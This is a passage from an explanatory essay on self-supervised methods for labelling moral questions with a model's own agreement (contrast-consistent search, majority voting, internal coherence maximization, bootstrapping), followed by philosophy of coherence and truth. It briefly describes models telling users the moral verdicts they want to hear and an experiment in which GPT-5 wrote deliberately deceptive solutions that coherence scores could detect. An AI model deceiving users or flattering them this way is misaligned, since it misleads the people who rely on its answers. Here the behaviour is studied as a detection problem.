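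This reply defeats the crudest version of the argument. A model that is 90% confident in each of 21 comparisons would incur a penalty of about 46 for reversing them all, so training that starts from its existing verdicts is very unlikely to end with every verdict reversed. The reply also explains why none of the theories above rejects the fifth judgment, which rests on dominance. Rejecting it would mean accepting that World 5 is at least as good as World 1, although everyone in World 5 is worse off than anyone in World 1.

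It helps much less with the remaining options, because people who have thought carefully about them disagree widely about how hard each one is to accept. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has defended the Repugnant Conclusion, though Arrhenius finds his arguments less than satisfactory. Arrhenius also notes that Erik Carlson has some doubts about whether the Sadistic Conclusion is unacceptable. Knutsson rejects the common claim that every theory of population ethics has counterintuitive implications, and traces the disagreement to differences in judgments, intuitions and background ideas. For example, people disagree about whether one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering. Someone who doesn't think it can gives up almost nothing by dropping the limited priority condition.

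How sure a language model is of each verdict depends on its training data and tuning, so two models could apply the same checks, revise the verdicts they are least sure of, and end up with different views. As with the cycle of three acts, this kind of repair helps only if the model tends to be less sure of its mistaken verdicts than of its correct ones. Developers can test this on easy cases where they have an answer key. To test it on the five worlds, they would first have to know which ranking is right.

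## Methods that build labels from a model's own agreement

When a model's verdicts conflict, a developer can keep the most confident ones and change the others. Several algorithms automate versions of this process for thousands of questions at once to produce training labels. Their inventors tested them mainly on questions with known answers, and other researchers have since tried some of them on moral questions.

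### Contrast-consistent search

As a language model reads a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a pattern in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe, which is a short formula that takes in activations and gives a probability that the statement is true. The language model itself doesn't change, and the method ignores what it would have answered. For a moral question, the steps would be:

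1. Write the question once with each answer: "Did the landlord act wrongly? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Did the landlord act wrongly? No" ($x^-$).
2. Record the activations for both.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
4. Repeat this for many questions, and adjust the probe until the average of the following loss is as low as possible.

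$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the probe gives. The squared difference is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gives 0.5 would also have zero consistency loss, so the other term, the confidence loss, penalizes the smaller of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a total loss of 0.25.

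The loss contains no information about which statements are true. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of 0.01. The inverted probe gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" and has the same loss, though it labels the landlord's conduct acceptable instead of wrong. A probe and its inversion have the same loss whenever the two probabilities add up to exactly 1.

Burns and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the accuracy of both versions and reporting the higher one. A probe that is right 30% of the time therefore counts as 70% accurate, and no probe can score below 50%. This is a fair test of whether the activations contain the information, but it uses labels to choose the direction. They also describe a way to choose it without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false.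 The group in which the probe puts that combined claim is therefore the false one. Burns and colleagues present this as possible in principle, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, still chose the direction that scored better.

The original experiments covered six models and ten datasets, on subjects such as review sentiment, news topics and common sense. Averaged over five of the models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, while a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd wrong answers. This cut UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe on the same model did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8%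 after). A probe like this would be useful if a model tended to tell users the moral verdict they wanted to hear, but none of the ten datasets was about morality.

### Majority-vote rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds labels using only the model's own answers. The model answers the same question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The model answers the questions again as training changes it, so the labels can change too.

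Zuo and colleagues trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. The score of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on a 2024 US mathematics competition. Its average over three mathematics tests and one science test rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. The researchers didn't test moral questions.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The sample may not represent the model's usual answers, or the model may give the wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose the landlord acted wrongly, but a model answers "permissible" 70% of the time. The majority of five answers will be "permissible" about 84% of the time, and the majority of 65 answers more than 99% of the time. Taking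 more samples makes the wrong label more likely, and training on that label pushes the model's rate of wrong answers from 70% toward 100%. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer generally can't detect this error without outside supervision.

Contested cases have the opposite problem. If a model answers "permissible" 52% of the time, the majority of 65 answers will be "permissible" only about 63% of the time. The label is then not much better than a coin toss, but the reward still increases the lead of whichever answer is ahead, so a model that was reasonably uncertain may end up giving a firm verdict.

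Training on a model's own agreement can also strengthen biases that affect all its answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that such a bias is rewarded on every problem, while a tendency specific to one problem is rewarded only on that problem. The lean toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in moral answers is a bias of this kind, so voting could strengthen it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that rewards based on a model's own agreement improve performance at first but later lead to collapse, and that small training sets can prevent the collapse.

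### Internal coherence maximization

Majority voting treats each question separately, so it can label the waiter's action wrong and the landlord's acceptable without any penalty. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) compares labels across questions. Wen and colleagues start with a list of claims, such as "The waiter acted wrongly", and the algorithm labels each one true or false. It then scores the whole set of labelled claims, $D$.

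Part of the score is mutual predictability, which measures how well a pretrained model can infer each label from all the others:

$$P(D)=\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $D\setminus(x_i,y_i)$ is every other claim with its label. The algorithm gets each probability by putting the other labelled claims into the model's prompt and reading the probability the model assigns to $y_i$. The sum is 0 if the model assigns every label a probability of 1, and negative otherwise.

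Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. The algorithm therefore counts the pairs of labels that conflict, $I(D)$, under a rule that the researcher supplies. An example is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The combined score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\,P(D)-I(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability and usually starts at 50. With 2,000 claims there are $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, far too many to score, so the algorithm searches:

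1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim. Usually this is an unlabelled one related to a claim that already has a label, but it can also be one with a label that may need correcting.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely, given all the other labels.
4. Repair any conflicts. For each conflicting pair, try every consistent combination of labels and choose the one with the highest score.
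5. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by $d$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$.
6. Lower $T$ a little and return to step 2.

Occasionally accepting a worse labelling helps the search escape from labellings that no single change can improve. This technique is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of metal, and the number $T$ is called the temperature. In Wen and colleagues' formula, $T$ falls from 10 to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps, which reduces the chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 from about 61% to about 2%.

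The repair step is needed because the score penalizes conflicts only weakly. With $\alpha$ at 50, a conflict lowers the score by no more than a drop of a few hundredths in $P(D)$ would, and Wen and colleagues found that many conflicts remained without the repair. Repairing before scoring also makes the algorithm more likely to accept a correct label that contradicts wrong labels already in the set, because it can change those labels before it decides whether to accept the new one.

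### Six verdicts and two labellings

Suppose that, besides the landlord and the waiter, we consider a shopper who is given £20 too much change and keeps it. We write two opposite claims about each person, so exactly one claim in each pair can be true. The table compares two ways of labelling the six claims. The numbers in brackets are invented probabilities for how well the model can infer each label from the other five.

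| Claim | A: condemn all three | B: excuse only the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord acted wrongly | true (0.9) | false (0.6) |
| The landlord did nothing wrong | false (0.9) | true (0.6) |
| The waiter acted wrongly | true (0.9) | true (0.8) |
| The waiter did nothing wrong | false (0.9) | false (0.8) |
| The shopper acted wrongly | true (0.9) | true (0.8) |
| The shopper did nothing wrong | false (0.9) | false (0.8) |
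| $P(D)$ | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| Conflicts | 0 | 0 |
| Score with $\alpha=50$ | −31.6 | −95.7 |

Neither labelling contains a conflict, but ICM scores A higher because B's verdict on the landlord is hard to predict from the other two verdicts and makes them harder to predict. If the search had labelled both claims about the landlord "true", the repair step would have compared A with B and chosen A.

A third labelling, C, excuses all three people. If the model could infer each of C's labels with probability 0.85, C would score −48.8, which is worse than A but much better than B. If the landlord's case is different and B is correct, the algorithm would then rank the correct labelling last. With probabilities of 0.95, C would score −15.4, which is better than A. The choice between condemning everyone and excusing everyone therefore depends on what the model learned from its training text about people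 who keep money they received by mistake.

The search may also fail to find the best labelling. Suppose it has reached C, although A has a higher score. When it picks the claim that the landlord acted wrongly, it computes which label is most likely given the labels on the other claims, and the result is "false", the label the claim already has. The same happens with every other claim, so the search stays at C. Whether it reaches C depends partly on the random initial labels.

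### How accurate the labels are

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. For GSM8K, the algorithm labels solutions to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. For TruthfulQA, it labels whether answers repeat common misconceptions, and for Alpaca, it labels which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. They then trained Llama models on these labels and compared them with models trained on other labels, including golden labels, which are the benchmark's trusted answers, and human labels, which for Alpaca came from one person per example.

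| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Human labels | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Contrast-consistent search (probe only) | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

ICM nearly matches the golden labels on the two factual tasks. Contrast-consistent search does much worse, even though Wen and colleagues reported its accuracy for the best layer and the better direction. Its accuracy on Alpaca, the only value-laden task of the three, is 53%, barely above the 50% that choosing the better direction guarantees.

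The Alpaca test labels are the majority view of four people, so 68% means the model agreed with that majority about two-thirds of the time. That is 2.5 points higher than the result of training on one person's labels, perhaps because an individual's labels reflect quirks that the majority doesn't share. It doesn't show that the model is better than people at judging what is harmless.

Wen and colleagues also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the pretrained model label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. Because the responses were too long to fit into one prompt, the researchers used a variant of ICM that splits the data into groups, trains the model on the labels of all but one group, and uses it to relabel the group left out. Where labels conflict, the variant keeps the one the model is most confident in and changes the others to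 fit.

A reward model trained on these labels was then used to train the chatbot over 250,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. A second chatbot was trained with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. The two performed equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, scored the responses, so the results show only how highly that model rated them.

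Wen and colleagues had originally announced the method with a chatbot based on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, which beat its human-supervised counterpart. With Claude 4 Sonnet that advantage disappeared, and the unsupervised reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. People also still choose the question. The phrase "more helpful, harmless, and honest" points the model toward a concept it has already learned, and Wen and colleagues say that people would need to check that it interprets such instructions as intended. (The method fails when the model hasn't already learned the concept.)

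### Bootstrapped labelling

It's possible that much simpler methods would do as well. In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, took ICM apart to see which pieces matter. Their main alternative is bootstrapping:

1. Ask the pretrained model to label some claims without any examples.
2. Put eight of these claims and labels into a prompt, half of them "true" and half "false", and ask the model to label new claims.
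3. Put a larger number of the new labels into the next prompt, and continue.

The version that worked best also removed conflicts after each round. For example, if two solutions to a problem give different numbers, the one the model is more confident in can stay "true" and the other becomes "false". Bootstrapping doesn't calculate mutual predictability but may increase it indirectly, because the model bases each new label partly on earlier ones.

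This method closed 83–100% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many with golden labels. Training the model on such labels closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap. Even examples with random labels closed 53–93%, apparently because they show the model what kind of task it faces. On Alpaca, the most value-laden of these tasks, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of golden examples. Good performance on Alpaca therefore doesn't require coherent labels, and is weak evidence that coherence leads to better values.

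Shrivastava and colleagues also found a problem with the TruthfulQA result. The method is supposed to work without an answer key, but its consistency rule for that dataset used information from one. The rule required answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their true labels matched. Suppose the question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The dataset counts all four as false, so the algorithm must give them the same label. If the model gives one answer a high probability of being false, the rule can lead the algorithm to label the other three correctly as well.

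On Alpaca, the accuracy of labels from the published ICM code rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the code had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. ICM is also slow because each step checks a new label against all the existing ones, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four powerful chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

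With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, models trained on golden labels gained around 10 percentage points. Models trained on their own labels using the simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs give a model new knowledge, while these methods can only bring out knowledge it already has. They didn't test ICM at this scale.

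### Tests on moral questions

Researchers have now tried some of these methods on several moral and value-laden tasks.

| Task | Methods tested | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot response is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) | Contrast-consistent search, ICM, bootstrapping | The majority view of four people |
| Whether an everyday moral claim is true (Norm Bank) | ICM | Crowdworkers' judgments |
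| Whether acts, excuses and claims of desert are acceptable (ETHICS) | ICM | Labels on which most annotators agreed |
| Whether 213 groups of people have human rights | ICM | The Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
| What a country or party thinks about public questions | ICM | The group's most common answer in surveys |
| Whether an online comment is toxic | Contrast-consistent search, bootstrapping | The dataset's labels |
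| Whether a political value claim is true | Contrast-consistent search, bootstrapping | Neither answer; the method should be unsure |

The most direct test is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which applied ICM to four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model and more accurate than those from the chat versions of the same models. Three of the four models did slightly better after training on ICM's labels than after training on human ones.

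Results on ETHICS varied by topic. Accuracy on commonsense questions, such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, rose from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B and from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models reached only 60% on the part labelled "utilitarian", which asks which of two experiences is more pleasant, for example playing hide and seek with a little brother who giggles or with one who then naps without whining. A low score there is weak evidence about whether a model can apply utilitarianism to a moral case.

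These gains are impressive for a method that uses no labels, but they are measured against popular judgments. Norm Bank is meant to record what participants think, not to set a standard for what is right. ETHICS used annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and excluded ambiguous items. The experiment therefore shows that ICM can recover widely shared moral opinions, but it provides little evidence about contested cases. ETHICS also predates these models, so their training text may have included some of its questions.

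Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups, such as refugees, atheists and tall people, to make 8,094 claims. The pretrained models mislabelled 12.0% of the claims, the chat models 9.9%, and ICM 4.1%. A labelling that grants a right to every group is easier to predict than one with scattered exceptions, which may explain much of the improvement. Favouring uniform labels helps here because human rights belong to everyone, but in the toy example it counted against the labelling that excused only the landlord.

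Some of the errors may not be moral errors either. Accepting a claim that members of a group "are tortured", for example, counts as an error, but the model may be reporting an injustice without endorsing it. All the models did much better on claims about what rights people should have.

Alizadeh and colleagues also trained reward models on Norm Bank. ICM labelled 4,000 of about 199,000 examples, and a model trained on those 4,000 labelled the rest. The final reward model agreed with the human judgments 71.3–75.4% of the time, nearly as often as one trained on human labels. In direct comparisons, a chatbot trained with it beat one trained with the human-supervised reward model 71.7% of the time. It's unclear what the winning responses were better at, since the winner's reward model was no better at predicting human judgments.

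Value claims with no agreed answer are a harder test. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political statements typical of liberals or conservatives. A good method would label the mathematics with high confidence and the politics with low confidence, but every method they tested gave about the same confidence on both. An informal experiment suggests that the labels may not be about right and wrong. In a comment on the post by Wen and colleagues, a reader described running a similar algorithm on everyday dilemmas. According to the explanation the system generated when prompted, its labels separated restraint, self-care and keeping to principles from assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end, and many people would want a good person to have some of each.

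Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that there are many value systems and use ICM to find each one. They name a group, such as Brazilians or Republicans, and ICM labels survey answers as that group would give them. The labelled answers then serve as examples in a chat model's prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, the model predicted the most common answer in a country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from real survey results. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Nigeria was among the countries for which the method did worst, probably because the training text contained less about those countries.

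This meets Mahbub and colleagues' standard for success. But the same pretrained model and algorithm produce one set of mutually predictable answers when the prompt names Democrats and another when it names Republicans.

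## When coherence is evidence of truth

Coherence alone can't make answers right, since ICM can find rival coherent sets of answers for Democrats and Republicans. Yet its labels are mostly correct on mathematics and common misconceptions, so coherence must sometimes be evidence of truth. Machine learning researchers attribute this to what the model learned before the search began. Philosophers have long debated another explanation, that agreement among independent witnesses is evidence. A developer can trust coherent moral verdicts only if the conditions of at least one of these explanations hold.

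### Coherence as a short description

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers $\pi$ as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to all of them together:

$$\chi(\pi)=\sum_{n}\log_2 p\big(a_n \mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}\big)$$

The model predicts the first answer, $a_1$, without being given any other answers, then the second given the first, and so on. (ICM also conditions each prediction on the later answers.) In theory the order of the questions doesn't affect the total, but for real language models this is only approximately true.

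Qiu and colleagues illustrate the definition with two questions: which sauce do you use for burgers, and which for fries? These are the probabilities of each pair of answers:

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fries: mayo** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fries: ketchup** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Fries: other** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

A model that scores only burgers will rank mustard and "other", at 0.35 each, above mayo, at 0.3. But the most probable pair is mayo with both, which has a probability of 0.3 and a coherence score of −1.74. Mustard with ketchup has a probability of only 0.175 and a coherence score of −2.51.

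Without the minus signs, these scores are also description lengths in bits. The best possible code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a message with probability $p$, so the mayo pair takes 1.74 bits to describe, and mustard and ketchup take 2.51. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description, given what the model has already learned. Answers that follow from one familiar rule have a short description because the first few make the rest predictable, while unrelated exceptions make it longer.

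The most coherent answers in this example, the mayo pair, are more likely to both be right than mustard and ketchup, but they're less accurate on average. Mayo has a 30% chance of being right on each question, so we can expect 0.6 right answers from it, compared with 0.7 from mustard and ketchup.

### What the accuracy bound assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence can help a developer who has some labels. The developer has $N$ labels for randomly chosen questions and looks for answers that fit the labels and are also coherent. If $\pi^*$ is the correct set of answers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

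$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\frac{2G+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}\,,\qquad G=-2\chi(\pi^*)+\log_2 e$$

The guarantee is strong if the developer has many labels and the pretrained model assigns high probability to the correct answers. Low probability makes $G$ large, which weakens the guarantee.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 yes/no moral questions and the model needs an average of 0.1 bits for each correct answer (a probability of about 93%). The correct set then takes 100 bits, and $G$ is about 201. To be 95% sure of at least 90% accuracy, the developer would need about 41,000 labels, or 41 per question. Even a guarantee of 50% accuracy would take more than 1,600. This is a worst-case bound and the real accuracy may be far higher, but the bound gives the developer little reason for confidence.

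The bound guarantees nothing without labels. Qiu and colleagues argue that the labels are already in the pretrained model, because its training text contained many right answers. They conjecture that maximizing coherence under such a model amounts to fitting those earlier answers too, if the number of new questions is about right. They support this with a heuristic argument and don't claim to have proved it.

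They prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the source that produces the right answers. In practice they take this to be a pretrained model, because it has learned from the largest sample. They warn that a method with the best worst-case guarantee can still do worse than others on typical questions. They also note that they haven't compared coherence with other ways of penalizing complicated sets of answers.

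### Small gains and a change of style

None of Qiu and colleagues' experiments used moral questions. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, then wrote solutions that it was told to make incorrect but convincing. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. But when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group raised one another's probability, the honest ones scored higher. They argue that a deceptive argument must avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits poorly with other work on the same topic. A false moral outlook needn't have this weakness, because all its judgments can follow from the same false principle.

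In another experiment, Llama 3.2 1B answered 100 school mathematics questions over 40 rounds. In each round, the prompt included a random quarter of its current answers as examples, and the model answered the other questions again. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 separate questions, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and usually came about halfway through, but finding that round requires an answer key. Meta reports 44.4% for this model on the same benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the method may mainly have recovered an ability the model already had.

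The choice of model for measuring coherence matters too. Qiu and colleagues measured coherence with pretrained, reasoning and chat-tuned versions of Qwen3, and tested whether it tracked the ratings of eight chatbots. The trend with increasing model size was best for the pretrained versions and worst for the chat-tuned ones. But the ratings come from people's votes for the answers they prefer, so they are weak evidence about truth.

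Pushing for coherence also had side effects. In early runs of the school mathematics experiment, the model sometimes settled on a narrow range of coherent but poor answers. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by generating about half of the new answers from the original prompt instead of the current examples. After many rounds, responses also sometimes became unnatural to human readers while still scoring well on automated tests.

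In the strangest case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. It did this over 2,048 rounds, each time seeing its other answers. The emotional answers kept their style, and the scientific ones moved toward it even though they were the majority, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers had picked the setup in which the effect was clearest, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

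### The source of moral answers

This theory works well when the people who wrote the training text usually knew the right answers. People who write about the capital of Australia have usually learned it from maps, books or a visit, so their errors are rare and mostly follow no pattern. For a pretrained model that imitates them, the truth will be easy to describe.

The text on moral questions expresses people's moral opinions, including those in sermons, novels, propaganda and arguments on internet forums. Whether these opinions are evidence of moral truth depends on one's metaethics. A realist who thinks that people can perceive moral facts, even imperfectly, can treat their writing as evidence of those facts. A constructivist might say that the right source is what people would conclude after ideal deliberation, and the internet contains little of that. Either way, the model approximates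 what people wrote, so maximizing coherence favours the most compressible moral view in their writing.

That needn't be the most common view. Imagine that 99% of writers decide moral questions case by case. On each of 30 questions they give the common-sense answer 80% of the time, independently of their other answers. The remaining 1% follow a strict doctrine and always give the same 30 answers. Hardly any of the first group agree with common sense on every question, so the full set of common-sense answers has a probability of only

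$$0.99\times 0.8^{30}\approx 0.12\%$$

The doctrine's set has a probability of 1%. Describing common sense takes 9.7 bits and describing the doctrine takes 6.6, so coherence selects the doctrine, which one writer in a hundred holds. With 20 questions or fewer, coherence would have selected common sense. Real opinions are more connected than this, but the example shows how adding questions can help a rigid minority.

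Qiu and colleagues recognize that the method can settle on answers that are coherent but false. To prevent this, they require the correct answers to be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the model. If common sense is right about all 30 questions in the example, the correct set takes 9.7 bits and an average set takes about 21.5. The example therefore easily meets the requirement, but the method still selects the doctrine's answers.

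A preference for short descriptions should help if the correct moral view is itself compressible, as it would be if utilitarians are right to derive every verdict from one principle. Kant also derived moral duties from one principle, but Ross thought that there were several basic duties with no fixed ranking. A preference for simplicity therefore favours some moral theories over others before the model has considered any cases. The length of a theory's description also depends on what the model has read. A famous doctrine takes few bits to indicate, however complicated it is, because the model can already predict what its followers will say.

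Qiu and colleagues answer the worry about coherent falsehoods by saying that the training data rules out most of them. They add that ideologies such as the moral defence of slavery have almost always turned out to be incoherent with new observations, such as the idea of universal human rights. But a defender of slavery could have restored coherence by rejecting universal rights. The example also depends on a new idea, whereas a search over a fixed model's answers adds no new evidence. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the available signals are enough to single out one best equilibrium.

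### Independent witnesses

The philosophical explanation starts with C. I. Lewis's 1946 observation that several unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable if they tell it independently. Each of them could have told many different false stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all chose the same one.

For a claim that is either true or false, let $p$ be its probability before anyone speaks and $r$ the chance that each witness reports correctly. If two independent witnesses both say that the claim is true, its probability becomes

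$$\frac{p\,r^2}{p\,r^2+(1-p)(1-r)^2}$$

With $p=0.5$ and $r=0.6$ this is 0.36/0.52, or 69%. The table gives the results for other cases, again starting from 50%.

| Reliability of each witness | Two agree | Ten agree | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 2% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 98% | 65% |

Agreement therefore makes a claim more credible when the witnesses are right more often than not. If they are right only half the time, their agreement adds nothing, however many of them agree, and if they are usually wrong, it is evidence against the claim. A witness who copies another also adds nothing. If one witness is right 60% of the time and a second copies the first, the claim is still only 60% likely to be true.

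Witnesses who are usually wrong can still be useful when there are many possible answers. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness independently names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names a suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty rises from 10% to 20%. If two witnesses name the same suspect, it rises to 36%, and if three do, to 56%. This helps explain why agreement is informative in mathematics, where wrong answers can differ in countless ways. When the only options are "wrong" and "permissible", all errors on a question give the same answer, so mistaken judgments are much more likely to agree.

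Laurence BonJour thought that coherence among independent witnesses could create credibility even if none of them had any alone. Lewis disagreed, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved him right, at least on the usual definition of independence. If each report is just as likely when its claim is false as when it is true, the same holds for all the reports together, so their coherence is not evidence that they are true.

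BonJour's defenders have questioned the definitions. Roche argues in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010) that the need for individually credible witnesses doesn't show that coherentist justification fails to track truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the claim's probability at 50%. A report can raise a claim from 10% to 50% without making it more likely than not, and a second, equally strong independent report then raises it to 90%.

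Michael Huemer gave an early version of the proof against BonJour but later changed his mind and defended coherentism in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011). He proposes other definitions, under which a report can count as evidence if a second witness confirms it, even though it would be worthless if the second witness didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Huemer shows only that coherence could create credibility under these definitions, and that the standard definition of independence has proved useful in many other fields. On either view, developers need evidence that a model is more likely to agree with itself when its verdict is right.

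### Does more coherence mean more truth?

Even with credible and independent witnesses, a more coherent story may not be more probable. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued this in 1994 with a story about a detective. Several witnesses reported seeing Mr. Dunnit commit a murder, but another credible witness reported seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent because it explains the conflict. But the larger set includes another claim that could be false, so it is less likely to be entirely true. Similarly, if a model adds the principle "keeping money received by mistake is wrong" to its verdicts on the landlord and the waiter, the principle connects the verdicts but might be false, so the larger set is less likely to be entirely true.

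Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks the relevant question is whether each particular belief is likely to be true. The discovery of the twin makes it more likely that Dunnit is guilty. Anyone who only wanted to avoid having any false beliefs should believe almost nothing. These aims can also conflict in the other direction. In the sauce example, the mayo pair is the best bet for getting everything right but a worse bet on each question.

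Another reply, from Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson, is that the detective has evidence for the twin, so we should compare how probable the two sets are given all the reports behind them. The larger set can then be more probable. This defeats Klein and Warfield's general argument, but it doesn't show that coherence is evidence of truth.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that they don't always do so. They assume independent witnesses who are all equally reliable, and measure reliability on a scale from 0, where a report is worthless, to 1, where witnesses never report a falsehood. One of their examples compares two sets of three claims:

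| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the reports** | | |
| All three claims are true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one is false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two are false | 10% | 70% |
| All three are false | 55% | 5% |
| **After witnesses report all three** | | |
| All true, if reliability is 0.5 | 17% | 15% |
| All true, if reliability is 0.9 | 61% | 65% |

Any measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims gives the wrong result for witnesses with a reliability of 0.9 if it ranks Set 1 higher, and for witnesses with a reliability of 0.5 if it ranks Set 2 higher. This happens even though both sets were equally probable at the start. So if two equally reliable models each judge a different set of three moral cases, a developer can't tell from coherence alone which set of judgments is more likely to be entirely right, because the answer can depend on how reliable the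 models are.

Olsson later proved a related result using two witnesses who report the same thing. He varied how probable the claim was in advance and how likely the witnesses were to be reliable. For any measure of coherence that doesn't give all such pairs of matching reports the same score, he could find a case in which the more coherent reports were less likely to be true.

Bovens and Hartmann respond that the weakest assumption is that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent. Others want to hold more things fixed when comparing sets, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with enough such conditions coherence would track truth by definition. In simulations by Staffan Angere, also described in the encyclopedia, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one under almost all the established measures. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin,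 2023) proposes a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argues that coherence is probably our best available guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence. This modest claim suits contested moral questions, but the witnesses must still be somewhat reliable.

This debate also bears on how developers measure coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the joint probability of a set of claims, which is what Qiu and colleagues maximize, as a measure of its coherence. Suppose two witnesses both say that John committed a crime, while in another case one says "John or James" and the other says "John or Mary". The joint probability is the same in both cases, although only the first two witnesses agree completely. Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing by the probabilities of the individual claims:

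$$\frac{P(A\wedge B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

The score that separated honest from deceptive solutions in the experiment with GPT-5 is the logarithm of this ratio, so that result supports Shogenji's measure more directly than it supports maximizing joint probability. But the measure would be dangerous as a training target, because it doesn't reflect how plausible the claims are. Two claims that are always true or false together score 100 if each has a 1% chance of being true, while two independent claims score 1 even if each is 90% likely.

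### Many answers from one model

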